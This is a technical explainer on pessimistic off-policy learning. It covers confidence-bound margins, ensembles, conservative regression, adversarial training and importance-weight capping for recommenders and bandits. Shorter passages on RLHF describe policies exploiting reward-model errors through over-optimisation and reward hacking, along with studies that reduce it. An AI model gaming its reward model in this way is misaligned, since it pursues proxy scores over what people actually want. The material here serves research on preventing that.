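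LCB raised the click rate over ordinary ridge regression by 16% on average, and by 95% in the best case. The gains were largest with small logs, large catalogues and little randomness in the logging policy. Under uniform logging the click rate hardly changed, as expected from the argument about equal margins, although disappointment still fell. This result is better evidence than the average gain that the method works for the stated reason, because the average depends on the mix of settings.

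In the hardest setting, with 250 items and no random exploration, ordinary ridge regression predicted a click rate of 6.8%, but the actual rate was 1.6%. LCB removed this gap of 5.2 percentage points and raised the click rate by 28%, to about 2.0%. The paper calls the original overestimate "a factor of 3.25", which is the error divided by the actual rate. The prediction was about 4.25 times the actual rate.

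Raising α always reduced disappointment, and a large enough α made the model predict fewer clicks than it got. The α that earned the most clicks also brought disappointment close to zero. It would be useful if this held in general, because a service can measure disappointment after deployment, but nothing guarantees that it does.

The users were simulated, and their clicks came from a model that describes users and items by a few hidden traits, which is simpler than real behaviour. The catalogues were also small. With 100,000 items, the matrix for each action would have 10 billion entries, so the method would be impractical even when split into separate inversions. Jeunen and Goethals suggest replacing the one-entry-per-item description with learned embeddings, which are short numerical descriptions that similar items share.

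The comparison also favours LCB somewhat, because α is tuned using true click rates. Jeunen and Goethals included zero among the values they tried, which gives ordinary ridge regression, so the tuned version will hardly ever do worse than that baseline. A team with only a log cannot measure true click rates and must set α in some other way. The experiments also did not include policies trained with IPS. Jeunen and Goethals report better results than those published for such methods in the same simulator, but this is weaker evidence than a direct comparison.

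### Margins for neural networks

Many services predict rewards with neural networks, which have no exact posterior available, but several approximations exist. It is most important that the margin grows for actions that the log rarely contains, since α can correct a margin that is uniformly too wide or too narrow.

A *bootstrap ensemble* trains perhaps ten networks, each on a new log made by drawing records at random with replacement from the original until the new log is as long. The average of the networks' predictions is the estimate, and their standard deviation is the margin. A *deep ensemble* is simpler because it trains every network on the full log and varies only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the records.

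*Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (Jain and Bates, 2025) splits the uncertainty that the bootstrap measures into a part from data sampling and a part from randomness in training. Deep ensembles capture only the training part. This was the larger part in the paper's classification experiments, which helps to explain why deep ensembles do well in practice. This result may be less reassuring for a log of user feedback. We are unsure about an item with two impressions mainly because two other users might have responded differently, and networks that all train on the same two records can easily agree about it.

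The bootstrap can also underestimate uncertainty for items with few impressions. If the system showed an item twice and got two clicks, every resampled log that contains the item gives it a click rate of 100%. A model that estimates each item separately will then show no spread for it, even though such items cause the optimiser's curse. A prior corrects this. With the Beta(1,3) prior, two clicks in two impressions give a posterior mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.19.

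Neither kind of ensemble reveals an error that all its members share. In the straight-line example from Bastani and colleagues, every resample of the data gives the same wrong line, so the margin would be zero. Ridge regression has the same weakness, because its margin shrinks as the log grows even if the linear model is wrong.

*Monte Carlo dropout* needs only one network. It makes many predictions for the same input, switching off a random subset of the network's units each time, and uses their spread as the margin. *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation* (Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik, 2025) compares it with Gaussian processes and Bayesian neural networks. The Bayesian models became less certain in gaps between the training data and beyond their range, but dropout did not, at least in the implementation tested. This is a serious problem for pessimism, because subtracting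 a margin that is about as wide for rare actions as for common ones leaves the ranking almost unchanged.

*Last-layer Bayesian regression* treats the outputs of the network's second-to-last layer as fixed features and applies the ridge formulas to them. It requires just one matrix, as wide as that layer, and adds little computation to each prediction. However, the margin leaves out any uncertainty about the features. A network trained mostly on popular items may give an obscure item nearly the same features as a popular one, and the obscure item then gets a narrow margin despite having little data.

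*Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) surveys these methods, mainly for classification. It rates ensembles of separately trained networks as the gold standard, though they require the most computation, while some single-network methods that measure an input's distance from the training data are nearly as good at recognising unfamiliar inputs. For a recommender, I would test the method directly by removing most records of some well-known items from the log, retraining, and checking whether the margins for those items widen.

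*Offline Neural Contextual Bandits* (2021) combines a neural reward model with a lower confidence bound (LCB) in an algorithm called NeuraLCB. The algorithm goes through the log as if the records were arriving live. At each record, it computes a lower bound for each action with the current network, stores the policy that picks the action with the highest bound, and then updates the network. The final policy is the average of all the stored policies. This procedure is mainly for the mathematical analysis, and a variant trains on random batches instead. Ensembles of reward models are also used in language-model training, which is a more demanding test of them.

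### Ranked lists

A search engine shows a ranked list, and even 20 items can form 116,280 ordered lists of four. Almost every possible list will be missing from the log, so a separate margin for each would be useless.

Cief, Kveton and Kompan (2022), in *Pessimistic Off-Policy Optimization for Learning to Rank*, compute lower bounds for items and combine them with a *click model*, a simple account of how people read a list. Each item has an attraction probability θ, the chance that a user who looks at the item clicks on it. They use three click models:

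| Click model | How the user reads | Value of a list |
|---|---|---|
| Cascade | From the top, stopping at the first click | 1 − Πₖ (1 − θₖ) |
| Dependent-click | From the top, continuing after a click at position k with probability λₖ | 1 − Πₖ (1 − (1−λₖ)θₖ) |
| Position-based | Looks at position k with probability pₖ | Σₖ pₖθₖ |

Here θₖ is the attraction probability of the item at position k, and λₖ is unrelated to the ridge penalty. All three values rise when any θ rises, so replacing each θ with a lower bound gives a lower bound on the list's value. If each item's bound fails with probability at most δ, the probability that at least one list's bound fails is at most δ times the number of items, regardless of the number of lists.

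Suppose the system shows two of the items A, B and C under the cascade model, and their click rates are the attraction probabilities. Choosing by raw rates gives A and B, with a predicted click probability of 0.71. Choosing by posterior mean minus one standard deviation gives C and B, with a lower bound of 0.46 on the click probability, compared with 0.35 for A and B.

The counts must also follow the click model. Under the cascade model, an item below the first click does not count as a failure, because the user never looked at it. From these counts, Cief and colleagues compute either a low quantile of a Beta posterior or a Hoeffding lower bound, which is the raw click rate minus √(log(1/δ)/(2n)). When the prior is unknown, they choose the Beta prior that makes the clicks across all items most likely. Hoeffding's bound needs no prior, but it does not account for the low variance of clicks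 when the click rate is low. At a rate of 1%, 1,000 observations give a standard error of 0.003, while the Hoeffding margin at δ = 0.2 is 0.028.

Cief and colleagues tested the method on the ten most frequent queries in a public log from the search engine Yandex. They fitted a click model to the log and used it to generate new clicks, so they knew the best list for each query. With 1,000 simulated lists per query, lower confidence bounds (LCBs) came closer to the best list than maximum-likelihood estimates did under all three models and for almost every δ. In another test, they used the first five days of data to choose δ = 0.2 and applied it to the other 23 days. In the published version, they report the largest gain at 100,000 lists. The margins helped little with far fewer lists because the estimates were too uncertain, and the gain was smaller with more lists because little uncertainty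 remained.

The method was also somewhat robust to a wrong click model. When the clicks came from a position-based model but the learner assumed the dependent-click model, the Beta-based LCBs had half the error of maximum likelihood, though IPS did better than both. The theoretical intervals were too conservative to be useful, so Cief and colleagues tuned δ instead. Their results therefore support the ranking rule, but the joint guarantee does not apply to the margins they used.

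### Choosing among sampled text responses

The last-layer method carries over to language models. In *best-of-N* sampling, a language model writes N responses to a prompt and a reward model picks the one with the highest predicted reward. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, pick the response with the highest lower bound instead:

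LCB = θ̂'φ − q √(φ'S²φ / n)

The vector φ holds 2,048 features of the prompt and response from a pretrained language model, S² is an estimated covariance matrix, n is the number of comparisons in the training data, and q is a quantile of the normal distribution. The full dataset has 42,306 comparisons built from people's ratings of responses, and 80% of them were used for training. The model also estimates how reliably different groups of people judge, which widens the margin.

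This bound is *asymptotic*, meaning its stated confidence level becomes exact only as the amount of data grows without limit and the number of features stays fixed. In simulations with three reward features and 200 to 600 comparisons, 95% intervals for the reward contained the true value between 92% and 95% of the time. Three features are a much easier case than 2,048. The margin also again treats the features as fixed.

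For the main test, a language model wrote 128 responses to each of 805 prompts. A separate reward model, Eurus-RM-7B, scored the chosen responses in place of human judges:

| N | Highest estimate | Highest lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 253.0 | 254.7 |
| 40 | 294.7 | 299.8 |
| 60 | 276.2 | 281.9 |
| 80 | 258.9 | 261.6 |
| 128 | 244.3 | 249.7 |

The lower bound did better at every N, by 0.7% to 2.2%. Liu and colleagues also added it to three other versions of best-of-N, which penalise unusual or short responses. Across all four versions, it did better in 17 of 20 comparisons. They give no standard errors for these scores, so some of the smaller differences may be noise.

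Both columns peak at N = 40 and then fall by about 17%. More candidates mean more chances to find a response that the reward model overrates, so the decline looks like over-optimisation. The margin did almost nothing to stop it, possibly because the largest errors came from the features, which this margin does not cover.

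## Training the reward regression to give low scores to poorly recorded actions

Conservative regression changes the training loss so that the reward model itself predicts low rewards for actions that the log rarely contains, which removes the need for a separate estimate of uncertainty. The service then shows the action with the highest prediction.

Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020) introduced the idea in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, where they trained simulated robots and video-game players from fixed records. In reinforcement learning, Q stands for the total future reward that follows an action. In a bandit problem, the only reward that follows an action is its own, so Q is an ordinary reward prediction and the method reduces to a regression with one extra term.

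### The one-step loss and its solution

The extra term needs a comparison policy μ, which could simply pick uniformly among the actions. The loss is

α · [ mean of Q under μ − mean of Q on logged actions ] + ½ · mean of (Q − r)² on the log

The squared error pulls each prediction towards the logged rewards. The term in brackets lowers predictions for the actions that μ takes and raises them for the actions in the log. These effects cancel for an action that is equally common under μ and in the log.

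Suppose that there is one context and that the model can give each action its own prediction. The derivative of the loss with respect to Q(a) is α(μ(a) − π₀(a)) + π₀(a)(Q(a) − r̂(a)), where r̂(a) is the average logged reward of a. Setting it to zero gives

Q(a) = r̂(a) − α( μ(a)/π₀(a) − 1 )

With a uniform μ, the three-action log gives these predictions:

| Action | μ/π₀ − 1 | α = 0 | α = 0.01 | α = 0.02 |
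|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16.00 | 0.500 | 0.340 | 0.180 |
| B | 3.86 | 0.429 | 0.390 | 0.351 |
| C | −0.63 | 0.355 | 0.361 | 0.368 |

A leads when α is below 0.006, B leads from there to 0.016, and C leads above that.

C's prediction rises above its click rate, so the predictions are not all lower bounds. Kumar and colleagues prove the weaker result that, if μ is the policy under evaluation and α is large enough, the average prediction over μ's actions is below μ's true value. Leaving out the upward push gives a lower bound for every action, but in this simple setting it subtracts α from every prediction, so the ranking stays the same.

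The penalty depends on each action's share of the log, whereas a confidence margin depends on the number of records, n. C has 46.5 times as many records as A, so a margin proportional to 1/√n is 6.8 times as large for A as for C, while the ratio μ/π₀ is 46.5 times as large. If the log grew a hundredfold with the same shares, the margins would shrink to a tenth but the conservative penalty would not change, so α should fall as the log grows. In Kumar and colleagues' bound, the α needed falls in proportion to 1/√n. The α needed also depends on the units of the reward, so a value tuned for clicks will not suit minutes watched.

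If an action never appears in the log, the loss has no squared-error term for it, so lowering its predicted reward always lowers the loss. The theory avoids this by restricting μ to logged actions. In a neural network, shared parameters and a limited number of training steps keep the prediction from falling indefinitely, but its final value does not estimate the action's reward or any other quantity.

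### Choosing the comparison policy

Kumar and colleagues mostly used a μ that favours actions with high predictions, because those are the ones a new policy would pick. For a softmax of the predictions, with a term that rewards randomness in μ, the bracket becomes

log Σₐ exp Q(a,c) − Q(aᵢ,c)

This is the standard loss of a classifier that predicts which action the system took, so the method adds α times an imitation loss to the regression loss. It needs no propensities, and Kumar and colleagues needed fewer than 20 extra lines of code. With click data, the predictions lie between 0 and 1, so their softmax is nearly uniform. The three raw click rates, for example, give probabilities of 0.36, 0.33 and 0.31. To concentrate the penalty on overrated actions, one has to multiply the predictions by a constant before taking the softmax.

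When there are too many possible actions to sum over, a search can find the overrated ones. Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, applied the same loss to designs such as protein sequences. They start from a recorded design, change it over 50 steps to raise the model's prediction, and train the model to give the result a lower score. The final search for a good design also takes 50 steps, so it stays in the region where training has lowered the model's overestimates.

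They also replace α with a limit τ on how far the average prediction for the comparison designs may exceed the average for the recorded ones. After they rescaled the objective, one τ worked for all their continuous tasks and another for all their discrete ones. Such a limit is easier to carry over between problems, but it doesn't determine how cautious to be. In the three-action log, a limit of zero with uniform μ requires an α of about 0.010, and B still ranks first.

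Kumar and colleagues originally tested their method on sequences of decisions, so their results are only indirect evidence of how well it would work on a log of clicks. The gains were largest with little data or with data from a mixture of policies. With 1% of the records from the game Q*bert, their method scored 14,012, against 384 for the better of two earlier methods. But with 10% of the records from another game, Asterix, it scored 156, against 189 for the better earlier method.

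### When μ is the policy in training

A fixed μ penalises the same actions throughout training. Alternatively, μ can be the current policy π, so that the penalty follows the policy wherever it moves. Training then alternates between fitting Q with μ = π and moving π towards the actions with the highest Q. It comes to rest when every action that π still takes has the same prediction:

r̂(a) − α( π(a)/π₀(a) − 1 ) = constant

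The same condition characterises the policy that maximises

Σₐ π(a) r̂(a) − (α/2) · χ²(π‖π₀)

because the derivative of (α/2) Σ π²/π₀ with respect to π(a) is α π(a)/π₀(a). Here χ² is the chi-squared divergence, which also determines the effective sample size. Lowering the regression's predictions for rare actions and penalising the policy for moving away from the log are therefore two forms of one method. Language-model training usually penalises KL divergence instead, which is gentler on large probability ratios.

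Kumar and colleagues prove a similar equivalence with α in place of α/2. Their policy maximises the lowered value itself, including the further fall in Q as π changes. Alternating updates hold Q fixed during each policy step, which halves the penalty.

If α is large enough for every action to keep some probability, the solution is π(a) = π₀(a) · (1 + (r̂(a) − r̄)/α), where r̄ is the average reward in the log. Using the true click rates assumed earlier, 0.30 for A and 0.35 for B and C, the three-action log gives:

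| α | A | B | C | n_eff | Estimated value | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 28.9% | 52.0% | 19.1% | 12 | 0.435 | 0.336 |
| 0.02 | 15.4% | 29.5% | 55.1% | 36 | 0.399 | 0.342 |
| 0.1 | 4.7% | 11.4% | 84.0% | 95 | 0.370 | 0.348 |
| Logging policy | 2.0% | 6.9% | 91.2% | 102 | 0.363 | 0.349 |

The penalty limits over-optimisation but does not reverse it. A's raw click rate is above average, so the solution always shows A more often than the logging policy did. With a uniform μ and α = 0.02, by contrast, a policy that chooses the action with the highest prediction shows only C and earns 0.350.

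At the resting point, Q is 0.363 for all three actions, which is the average reward in the log, so the reward model no longer ranks them. The service must deploy the policy, because picking the action with the highest Q would be arbitrary.

### The worst reward model that still fits the log

The general version of this method is a game. It scores each policy with the reward model that gives that policy the lowest value while still fitting the log, then picks the policy with the highest score. *Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) does this with a cut-off. It keeps every function that fits the data to within a set error and scores each policy by the lowest value that any of these functions predicts for it.

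*Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2022) replaces the cut-off with a weight β on the fitting error and measures each policy against the logging policy. In the one-step case, let L(π,f) be the average of f over π's actions minus its average over the logged actions. Let E(f) be the mean squared difference between f and the true expected reward r on the logged actions. For each π, the worst-case model f_π minimises L(π,f) + β·E(f). If f can take any values, this minimisation is conservative regression with α = 1/(2β).

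The general version matters because real reward models cannot set the predicted reward of each item independently. If a popular item and an obscure one have similar features, a network can hardly lower its prediction for the obscure item without also lowering it for the popular one, so the popular item's records limit how low the obscure item's prediction can go. The result is also related to the ridge lower bound. For a linear reward model whose coefficients lie in an ellipsoid around their estimate, *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) derives the lowest possible reward as the estimated reward minus a multiple of a square root with the same form as the ridge margin.

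Measuring against the logging policy gives a guarantee with a short proof. For any policy π,

L(π, f_π) ≤ L(π, f_π) + β·E(f_π) ≤ L(π, r) + β·E(r) = V(π) − V(π₀)

The first step holds because the error is never negative, the second because f_π is the minimiser, and the last because r has zero error. A policy's score therefore never exceeds its true improvement over the logging policy. The logging policy scores zero, so for any β the policy with the highest score is at least as good as the logging policy.

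The proof assumes that the reward model can represent the true rewards, that the candidate policies include the logging policy, and that the log is long enough to make the averages exact. A log of 102 records is far too short for that, which is why the penalised policies in the table earn slightly less than the logging policy.

At β = 0 the worst-case model ignores the rewards, so the method amounts to imitation. Cheng and colleagues suggest starting there and raising β gradually while measuring the results on live users. In one of their simulated control tasks, the trained policy beat the logging policy for every β they tried from 0.01 to 10, while a method that maximised a low estimate of the policy's absolute value beat it only in a narrow range.

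### Solving the game by alternating updates

1. Start with a simple policy, such as a uniform one.
2. Find the reward model f that minimises L + βE for the current policy.
3. Multiply the probability of each action by exp(η f(a,c)), where η is the step size, and rescale so that the probabilities sum to one.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 K times.
5. Deploy a mixture that picks one of the K policies at random for each decision.

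The mixture is necessary because the guarantee applies to the average of the K policies, and the last one may be worse.

Li, Zhang and Jiang (2026), in *Beyond State-wise Mirror Descent*, bound the loss from stopping after K rounds. For rewards between 0 and 1, this loss is at most √(D/(2K)), where D is the KL divergence of the comparison policy from the starting policy. If the comparison policy always shows C and the starting policy is uniform, D is 1.10 and the bound after 100 rounds is 0.074. Starting from the logging policy instead lowers D to 0.09 and the bound to 0.021. This loss is in addition to any caused by errors in the reward models.

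Step 3 updates each context separately, but a neural network shares its parameters across contexts, so an update that helps in one can do harm in another. Li and colleagues construct two contextual bandit problems and show that no update based only on averages over the log can succeed in both, even with unlimited data and exact reward models. This obstacle arises only when the log has a different mix of contexts from the one the policy will face, which could happen if the log comes from one country or season.

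The form of the fitting error also affects how quickly the loss bound shrinks as data is added. Zhu, Rashidinejad and Jiao (2023), in *Importance Weighted Actor-Critic for Optimal Conservative Offline Reinforcement Learning*, replace the squared error with an importance-weighted average error. Their bound shrinks with 1/√N for N records, compared with 1/N^(1/3) for the method of Cheng and colleagues, so halving it takes four times as much data instead of eight.

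The coverage requirement of Zhu and colleagues depends on 1 + χ² instead of the largest importance weight, which can be much higher. In a problem with two actions, if one has a propensity of 0.0001 and the new policy takes it 1% of the time, its weight is 100 but 1 + χ² is only 1.98.

### PET: a pessimistic reward model for summaries

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer, and a language model then trains to earn high predicted reward. A KL penalty usually keeps the language model close to a *reference policy*, the model before this training. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (Xu, Kang and colleagues, 2025) first applies the game to the reward model, in a step called PET, and then trains the language model without the KL penalty.

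For each prompt, PET draws one response by best-of-64 sampling with the current reward model and another directly from the reference policy. A gradient step then lowers the reward of the first response relative to the second, while a loss term with a weight of 10 keeps the model fitted to the human comparisons. This has the same structure as conservative regression, with best-of-64 sampling as μ and a preference loss in place of the squared error. PET doesn't need to train a policy inside the loop, because no rule for choosing among the 64 responses can do better under the current model than picking the highest-scoring one.

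Xu and colleagues tested PET on summaries of Reddit posts, using Pythia, a language model with one billion parameters, for both the policy and the reward model. They trained the policies with PPO, a standard policy-gradient algorithm. Another language model, Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct, judged how often each policy's summary beat a human one:

| Reward model | KL penalty | Win rate | KL divergence from reference |
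|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Yes | 40.2% | 9.2 |
| Ordinary | No | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| PET | Yes | 36.0% | 11.6 |
| PET | No | 40.8% | 114.0 |

Without the KL penalty, the ordinary reward model led to severe over-optimisation and PET did not. This is strong evidence that PET removed the errors that would otherwise have been exploited in this run. There is weaker evidence that PET produces better summaries than an ordinary reward model with a KL penalty. The win rates differ by 0.6 points, or 0.9 averaged over two random seeds, although PET won 57.2% of direct comparisons. In a second task, continuing film reviews with positive sentiment, PET's first run scored 98.3, compared with 95.0 for DPO, which trains directly on the preference pairs. PET averaged 96.1 over two seeds, so its second run scored about 93.9, below DPO.

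Xu and colleagues prove that PET's best-of-N policy does about as well as any other best-of-N policy that the data cover, provided the model class contains the true reward. Their theorem does not cover the PPO result. Best-of-64 sampling can make a response at most 64 times as likely, so its KL divergence from the model it samples from is at most log 64, or 4.2. The PPO policy reached a KL divergence of 114 from the reference policy, which is the same model sampled at a lower temperature. PET therefore lowered rewards only for responses fairly close to the starting model, and its success much further away depends on how the network generalised.

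The policies were also trained for a single epoch, so the result does not show that quality would hold up under longer optimisation. It also does not cover larger models or human judges. The later version of the paper, *Learning a Pessimistic Reward in RLHF*, adds that PET largely removed the reward model's preference for long responses, one of the easier errors for a policy to exploit.

Two more recent studies support the general approach but not the removal of the KL penalty. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) trained Llama policies with 3 and 8 billion parameters on reward models hardened against adversarial text. A language-model judge preferred these policies to ones trained on the ordinary reward models, and they drifted less from the reference policy. All of these runs kept a KL penalty.

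Ono, Ackermann and Nishimori (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, leave the reward model as it is and ask how small a change in its parameters would reverse an update, making a response less likely instead of more likely. They give less weight to responses whose updates a small change would reverse. This gave better win rates than the alternatives in most of their tests on summarisation and instruction following.

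### Distilling a policy from several reward models

The game can also use a small set of reward models. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2025) trains a policy to match a reward model directly. For any two responses, the difference in log(π/π_ref), multiplied by a constant, should equal the difference in predicted reward. Training needs only a squared loss on stored responses.

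The pessimistic version aims to maximise improvement over the reference policy under the worst reward model in a set. Fisch and colleagues show that this means choosing, among the policies that are optimal for some model in the set, the one closest to the reference policy in KL(π_ref‖π). This result requires the set to contain all weighted averages of its members. For example, if the set contains only two models with exactly opposite rewards, the policy with the best worst case is the reference policy, which is optimal for neither. In practice, each training batch uses the reward model that the policy already matches best, plus a KL penalty.

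Whether this helps depends on the set of models. If none of them is close to the truth, the worst case offers little protection. If the set is too broad, every change to the policy will score worse than the reference under at least one model, so the policy will stay at the reference.

Fisch and colleagues tested this on summaries, using deliberately biased data. They treated a reward model trained on human preferences as the truth and used it to relabel all the pairs. They then drew training sets of 30,000 pairs in which the longer summary won between 20% and 80% of the time. Their ensemble had five reward models, each trained on a subset with a different share of wins for the longer summary.

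When the longer summary won half the time or less, every method that used distillation beat DPO, and the pessimistic ensemble was generally the best. When the longer summary won more than 60% of the time, distillation from a single reward model without pessimism did best. DPO with the pessimistic penalty but no distillation did no better than the distillation methods.

The ensemble worked because its designers knew which bias to vary. On data that favoured short summaries, the policy mostly matched the ensemble members with the opposite bias, which were closer to the truth. An ensemble made from checkpoints of a single training run gave no improvement.

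On a dataset of helpful responses without an added bias, the pessimistic ensemble won 65.8% of comparisons against the starting model, compared with 65.6% for plain distillation and 64.2% for DPO. Distillation accounted for 1.4 points of the ensemble's 1.6-point gain over DPO, and pessimism added the other 0.2.

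## Policy gradients with controlled importance weights

IPS has no reward model, so pessimistic methods have to work through the importance weights. Some replace large weights with smaller ones, and others subtract a penalty that grows as the weights become more uneven.

### How one record takes over the gradient

The IPS estimate depends on the policy only through the probabilities π(aᵢ|cᵢ) of the logged actions. The gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, ∇π = π · ∇ log π. Differentiating the IPS formula with this identity gives the gradient stated earlier, (1/n) Σᵢ rᵢ · wᵢ · ∇ log π(aᵢ|cᵢ).

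For a softmax policy, each record raises the score of its logged action in proportion to rᵢwᵢ(1 − π(aᵢ|cᵢ)) and lowers the scores of the other actions.

In the three-action log, all 37 clicked records start with a weight of 1, so the single click on A supplies 1/37 of the total weight. When the policy shows A and C half the time each, that click has a weight of 25.5, while the 33 clicks on C have a combined weight of 18.1. The other impression of A got no click, so its zero reward keeps it out of the gradient. Without the one click, A's estimated click rate would be zero and training would make the policy show A less often from the first step.

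### Capping the weights

The simplest remedy replaces each weight w with min(w, M). If rewards are non-negative, this lowers the expected estimate by the average of r · max(w − M, 0), so the bias is largest for policies whose estimates rely on rare records. The estimates for always showing A, B and C are 0.294, 0.429 and 0.355 with M = 30, and 0.098, 0.294 and 0.355 with M = 10. A has the highest estimate when M is above 43.7, B when M is between 12.1 and 43.7, and C when M is below 12.1.

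Swaminathan and Joachims (2015), in *Counterfactual Risk Minimization*, suggest a cap near the ratio of the largest propensity to the smallest. Here that ratio is 46.5, and using it as the cap still results in A being selected. They also warn against very small caps, because all policies get the same estimate once every weight is at the cap.

A variant puts a floor τ under the propensity and uses π/max(π₀, τ) as the weight. *Learning from Logged Implicit Exploration Data* (2010) did this with estimated propensities, where an estimate near zero would otherwise produce a very large weight. For a policy that always shows one action, a floor of 0.1 gives the same result as a cap of 10, but the two differ for policies that mix actions. Under the cap, A keeps its full estimated click rate of 0.5 until the policy shows it 19.6% of the time, when its weight reaches 10. Above that probability, A's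 records add nothing to the gradient. The policy with the highest capped estimate therefore shows A 19.6% of the time, B 68.6% and C 11.8%. The floor reduces the credit for A at every probability, so the policy with the highest floored estimate always shows C.

### Penalising the variance

Capping treats two policies alike if their weights stay below M, even if one estimate is much noisier than the other. *Counterfactual risk minimisation*, which Swaminathan and Joachims introduced in the same paper, also subtracts a multiple of the standard error. With uᵢ = rᵢ · min(wᵢ, M), the objective is

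mean of u − λ √( variance of u / n )

Without a cap, the standard errors for always showing A, B and C are 0.500, 0.245 and 0.051. Subtracting one standard error from each estimate leaves 0, 0.184 and 0.304, so C clearly has the highest value.

The objective comes from a bound on the policy's true value, but the bound is too loose to use. It includes a term of at least 15M · log(10/δ)/(n−1), which is 7.9 for M = 10, n = 102 and δ = 0.05, although no reward exceeds 1. In practice one drops this term and tunes λ. Too large a λ is dangerous because it can favour items with no data. When λ exceeds 7.6 in this log, every policy that uses the logged actions scores below zero, so a policy that shows only never-logged items has the highest score, exactly zero.

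The square root ties all the records together, so a small random batch does not give an unbiased gradient of the penalty. The POEM algorithm (Policy Optimizer for Exponential Models) works around this:

1. At the current policy, replace the square root with its tangent line, which lies above it everywhere, and bound the squared mean inside the variance in the same way.
2. The resulting penalty contains only averages of uᵢ and uᵢ², so it splits into one term per record. Train on it with ordinary stochastic gradient steps for one pass over the log.
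3. Compute a new tangent at the new policy and repeat.

*Bayesian Counterfactual Risk Minimization* (2018) classifies this as majorisation-minimisation, a family of methods that optimise a sequence of simpler bounds. An exact step that improves the bound also improves the original objective.

Swaminathan and Joachims reported substantially better generalisation than earlier methods on several multi-label classification tasks. However, Sakhi, Alquier and Chopin (2023), in *PAC-Bayesian Offline Contextual Bandits With Guarantees*, point to two later studies in which policies trained with the tuned penalty failed to improve on the logging policy. They also object that tuning involves training one policy for each λ and choosing among them with held-out IPS estimates, the kind of noisy estimates the penalty was meant to guard against.

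### Smoother ways to shrink a weight

*Implicit exploration* adds a constant γ to every propensity, as if the logging policy had explored a little more than it did. *Exponential smoothing* raises the propensity to a power α between 0 and 1. *Logarithmic smoothing* takes the logarithm of the whole weighted reward. The table gives each method's estimate for always showing one action, then the mixture of actions that maximises the estimate. The last column assumes, as before, that the true click rates are 0.30 for A and 0.35 for B and C.

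| Method | Term for each record | A | B | C | Best mixture (% A, B, C) | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPS | rπ/π₀ | 0.500 | 0.429 | 0.355 | 100, 0, 0 | 0.300 |
| Cap, M = 30 | r · min(π/π₀, M) | 0.294 | 0.429 | 0.355 | 59, 41, 0 | 0.321 |
| Cap, M = 10 | r · min(π/π₀, M) | 0.098 | 0.294 | 0.355 | 20, 69, 12 | 0.340 |
| Variance penalty, λ = 1 | IPS minus one standard error | 0.000 | 0.184 | 0.304 | 4, 12, 84 | 0.348 |
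| Implicit exploration, γ = 0.05 | rπ/(π₀ + γ) | 0.141 | 0.248 | 0.336 | 0, 0, 100 | 0.350 |
| Exponential smoothing, α = 0.8 | rπ/π₀^α | 0.228 | 0.251 | 0.348 | 0, 0, 100 | 0.350 |
| Logarithmic smoothing, λ = 0.1 | log(1 + λrπ/π₀)/λ | 0.177 | 0.264 | 0.337 | 10, 21, 69 | 0.345 |

Implicit exploration multiplies an action's estimated reward by π₀/(π₀ + γ), which is 0.28 for A and 0.95 for C when γ = 0.05. A ranks first when γ is below 0.005, B when it is between 0.005 and 0.016, and C when it is higher. Exponential smoothing multiplies the estimate by π₀^(1−α). This factor never reaches zero, but the method has no built-in limit on the importance weights. A ranks first when α is above 0.91, and C when it is below.

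Logarithmic smoothing acts like a soft cap at 1/λ. A weighted reward x that is small compared with 1/λ becomes about x − λx²/2, so the method also resembles a penalty on the average squared weighted reward. For larger x, the smoothed value keeps growing, but only logarithmically. Smoothing divides each record's contribution to the gradient by 1 + λx, which is 6.1 for the click on A when its weight is 51.

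Implicit exploration and exponential smoothing give objectives that are linear in π, so choosing a single action in each context maximises them. With the capped weight, the variance penalty or logarithmic smoothing, the gain from raising an action's probability shrinks as that probability rises, so the best policy can be a mixture of actions. The variance penalty gives almost the same mixture as conservative regression with α = 0.1, because the variance grows with the chi-squared divergence.

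### Why smaller weights are pessimistic only for non-negative rewards

If rewards are non-negative, replacing each weighted reward with a value between zero and the original cannot raise the expected estimate, which is then at most the policy's true value. This pessimism holds only on average, so the estimate from a single log can still be too high.

Coding a click as 0 and no click as −1 subtracts 1 from every reward, which does not change which policies are better. However, shrinking the weights now moves every estimate up towards zero. With the same cap of M = 10, the estimates for A, B and C become −0.098, −0.392 and −0.645, so A is now selected instead of C.

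Adding a positive constant has the opposite effect. If a click counts as 2 and no click as 1, implicit exploration with γ = 0.05 lowers the estimate for A by 1.08 instead of 0.36. Swaminathan and Joachims recommend always subtracting the lowest possible reward and dividing by the range, so that rewards run from 0 to 1. They argue that this gives the tightest guaranteed bound available without further assumptions.

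### Propensity overfitting and self-normalised weights

A policy can also exploit the weights without any lucky rewards. *The Self-Normalized Estimator for Counterfactual Learning* (Swaminathan and Joachims, 2015) gives an example, restated here with 100 contexts and 100 actions. The right action for each context earns 2, every other action earns 1, and the logging policy chooses uniformly. If no context occurs twice in the log, a policy that repeats the logged action in each context gives every record a weight of 100. IPS then estimates its value as at least 100, although no policy can earn more than 2. If we subtract 2 from every reward, a policy that avoids all the logged actions gets an estimate of zero, the same as the best policy.

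They call this *propensity overfitting*. The average weight, which should be close to 1, reveals it: in the two cases above it is 100 and 0. The *self-normalised* estimate divides by the sum of the weights:

Σᵢ wᵢrᵢ / Σᵢ wᵢ

The estimate always lies between the lowest and highest logged reward, and adding a constant to the rewards adds the same constant to the estimate. It is biased on a finite log, but the bias vanishes as the log grows. Combining it with the variance penalty gives Norm-POEM, which consistently beat the version based on ordinary IPS in the paper's experiments.

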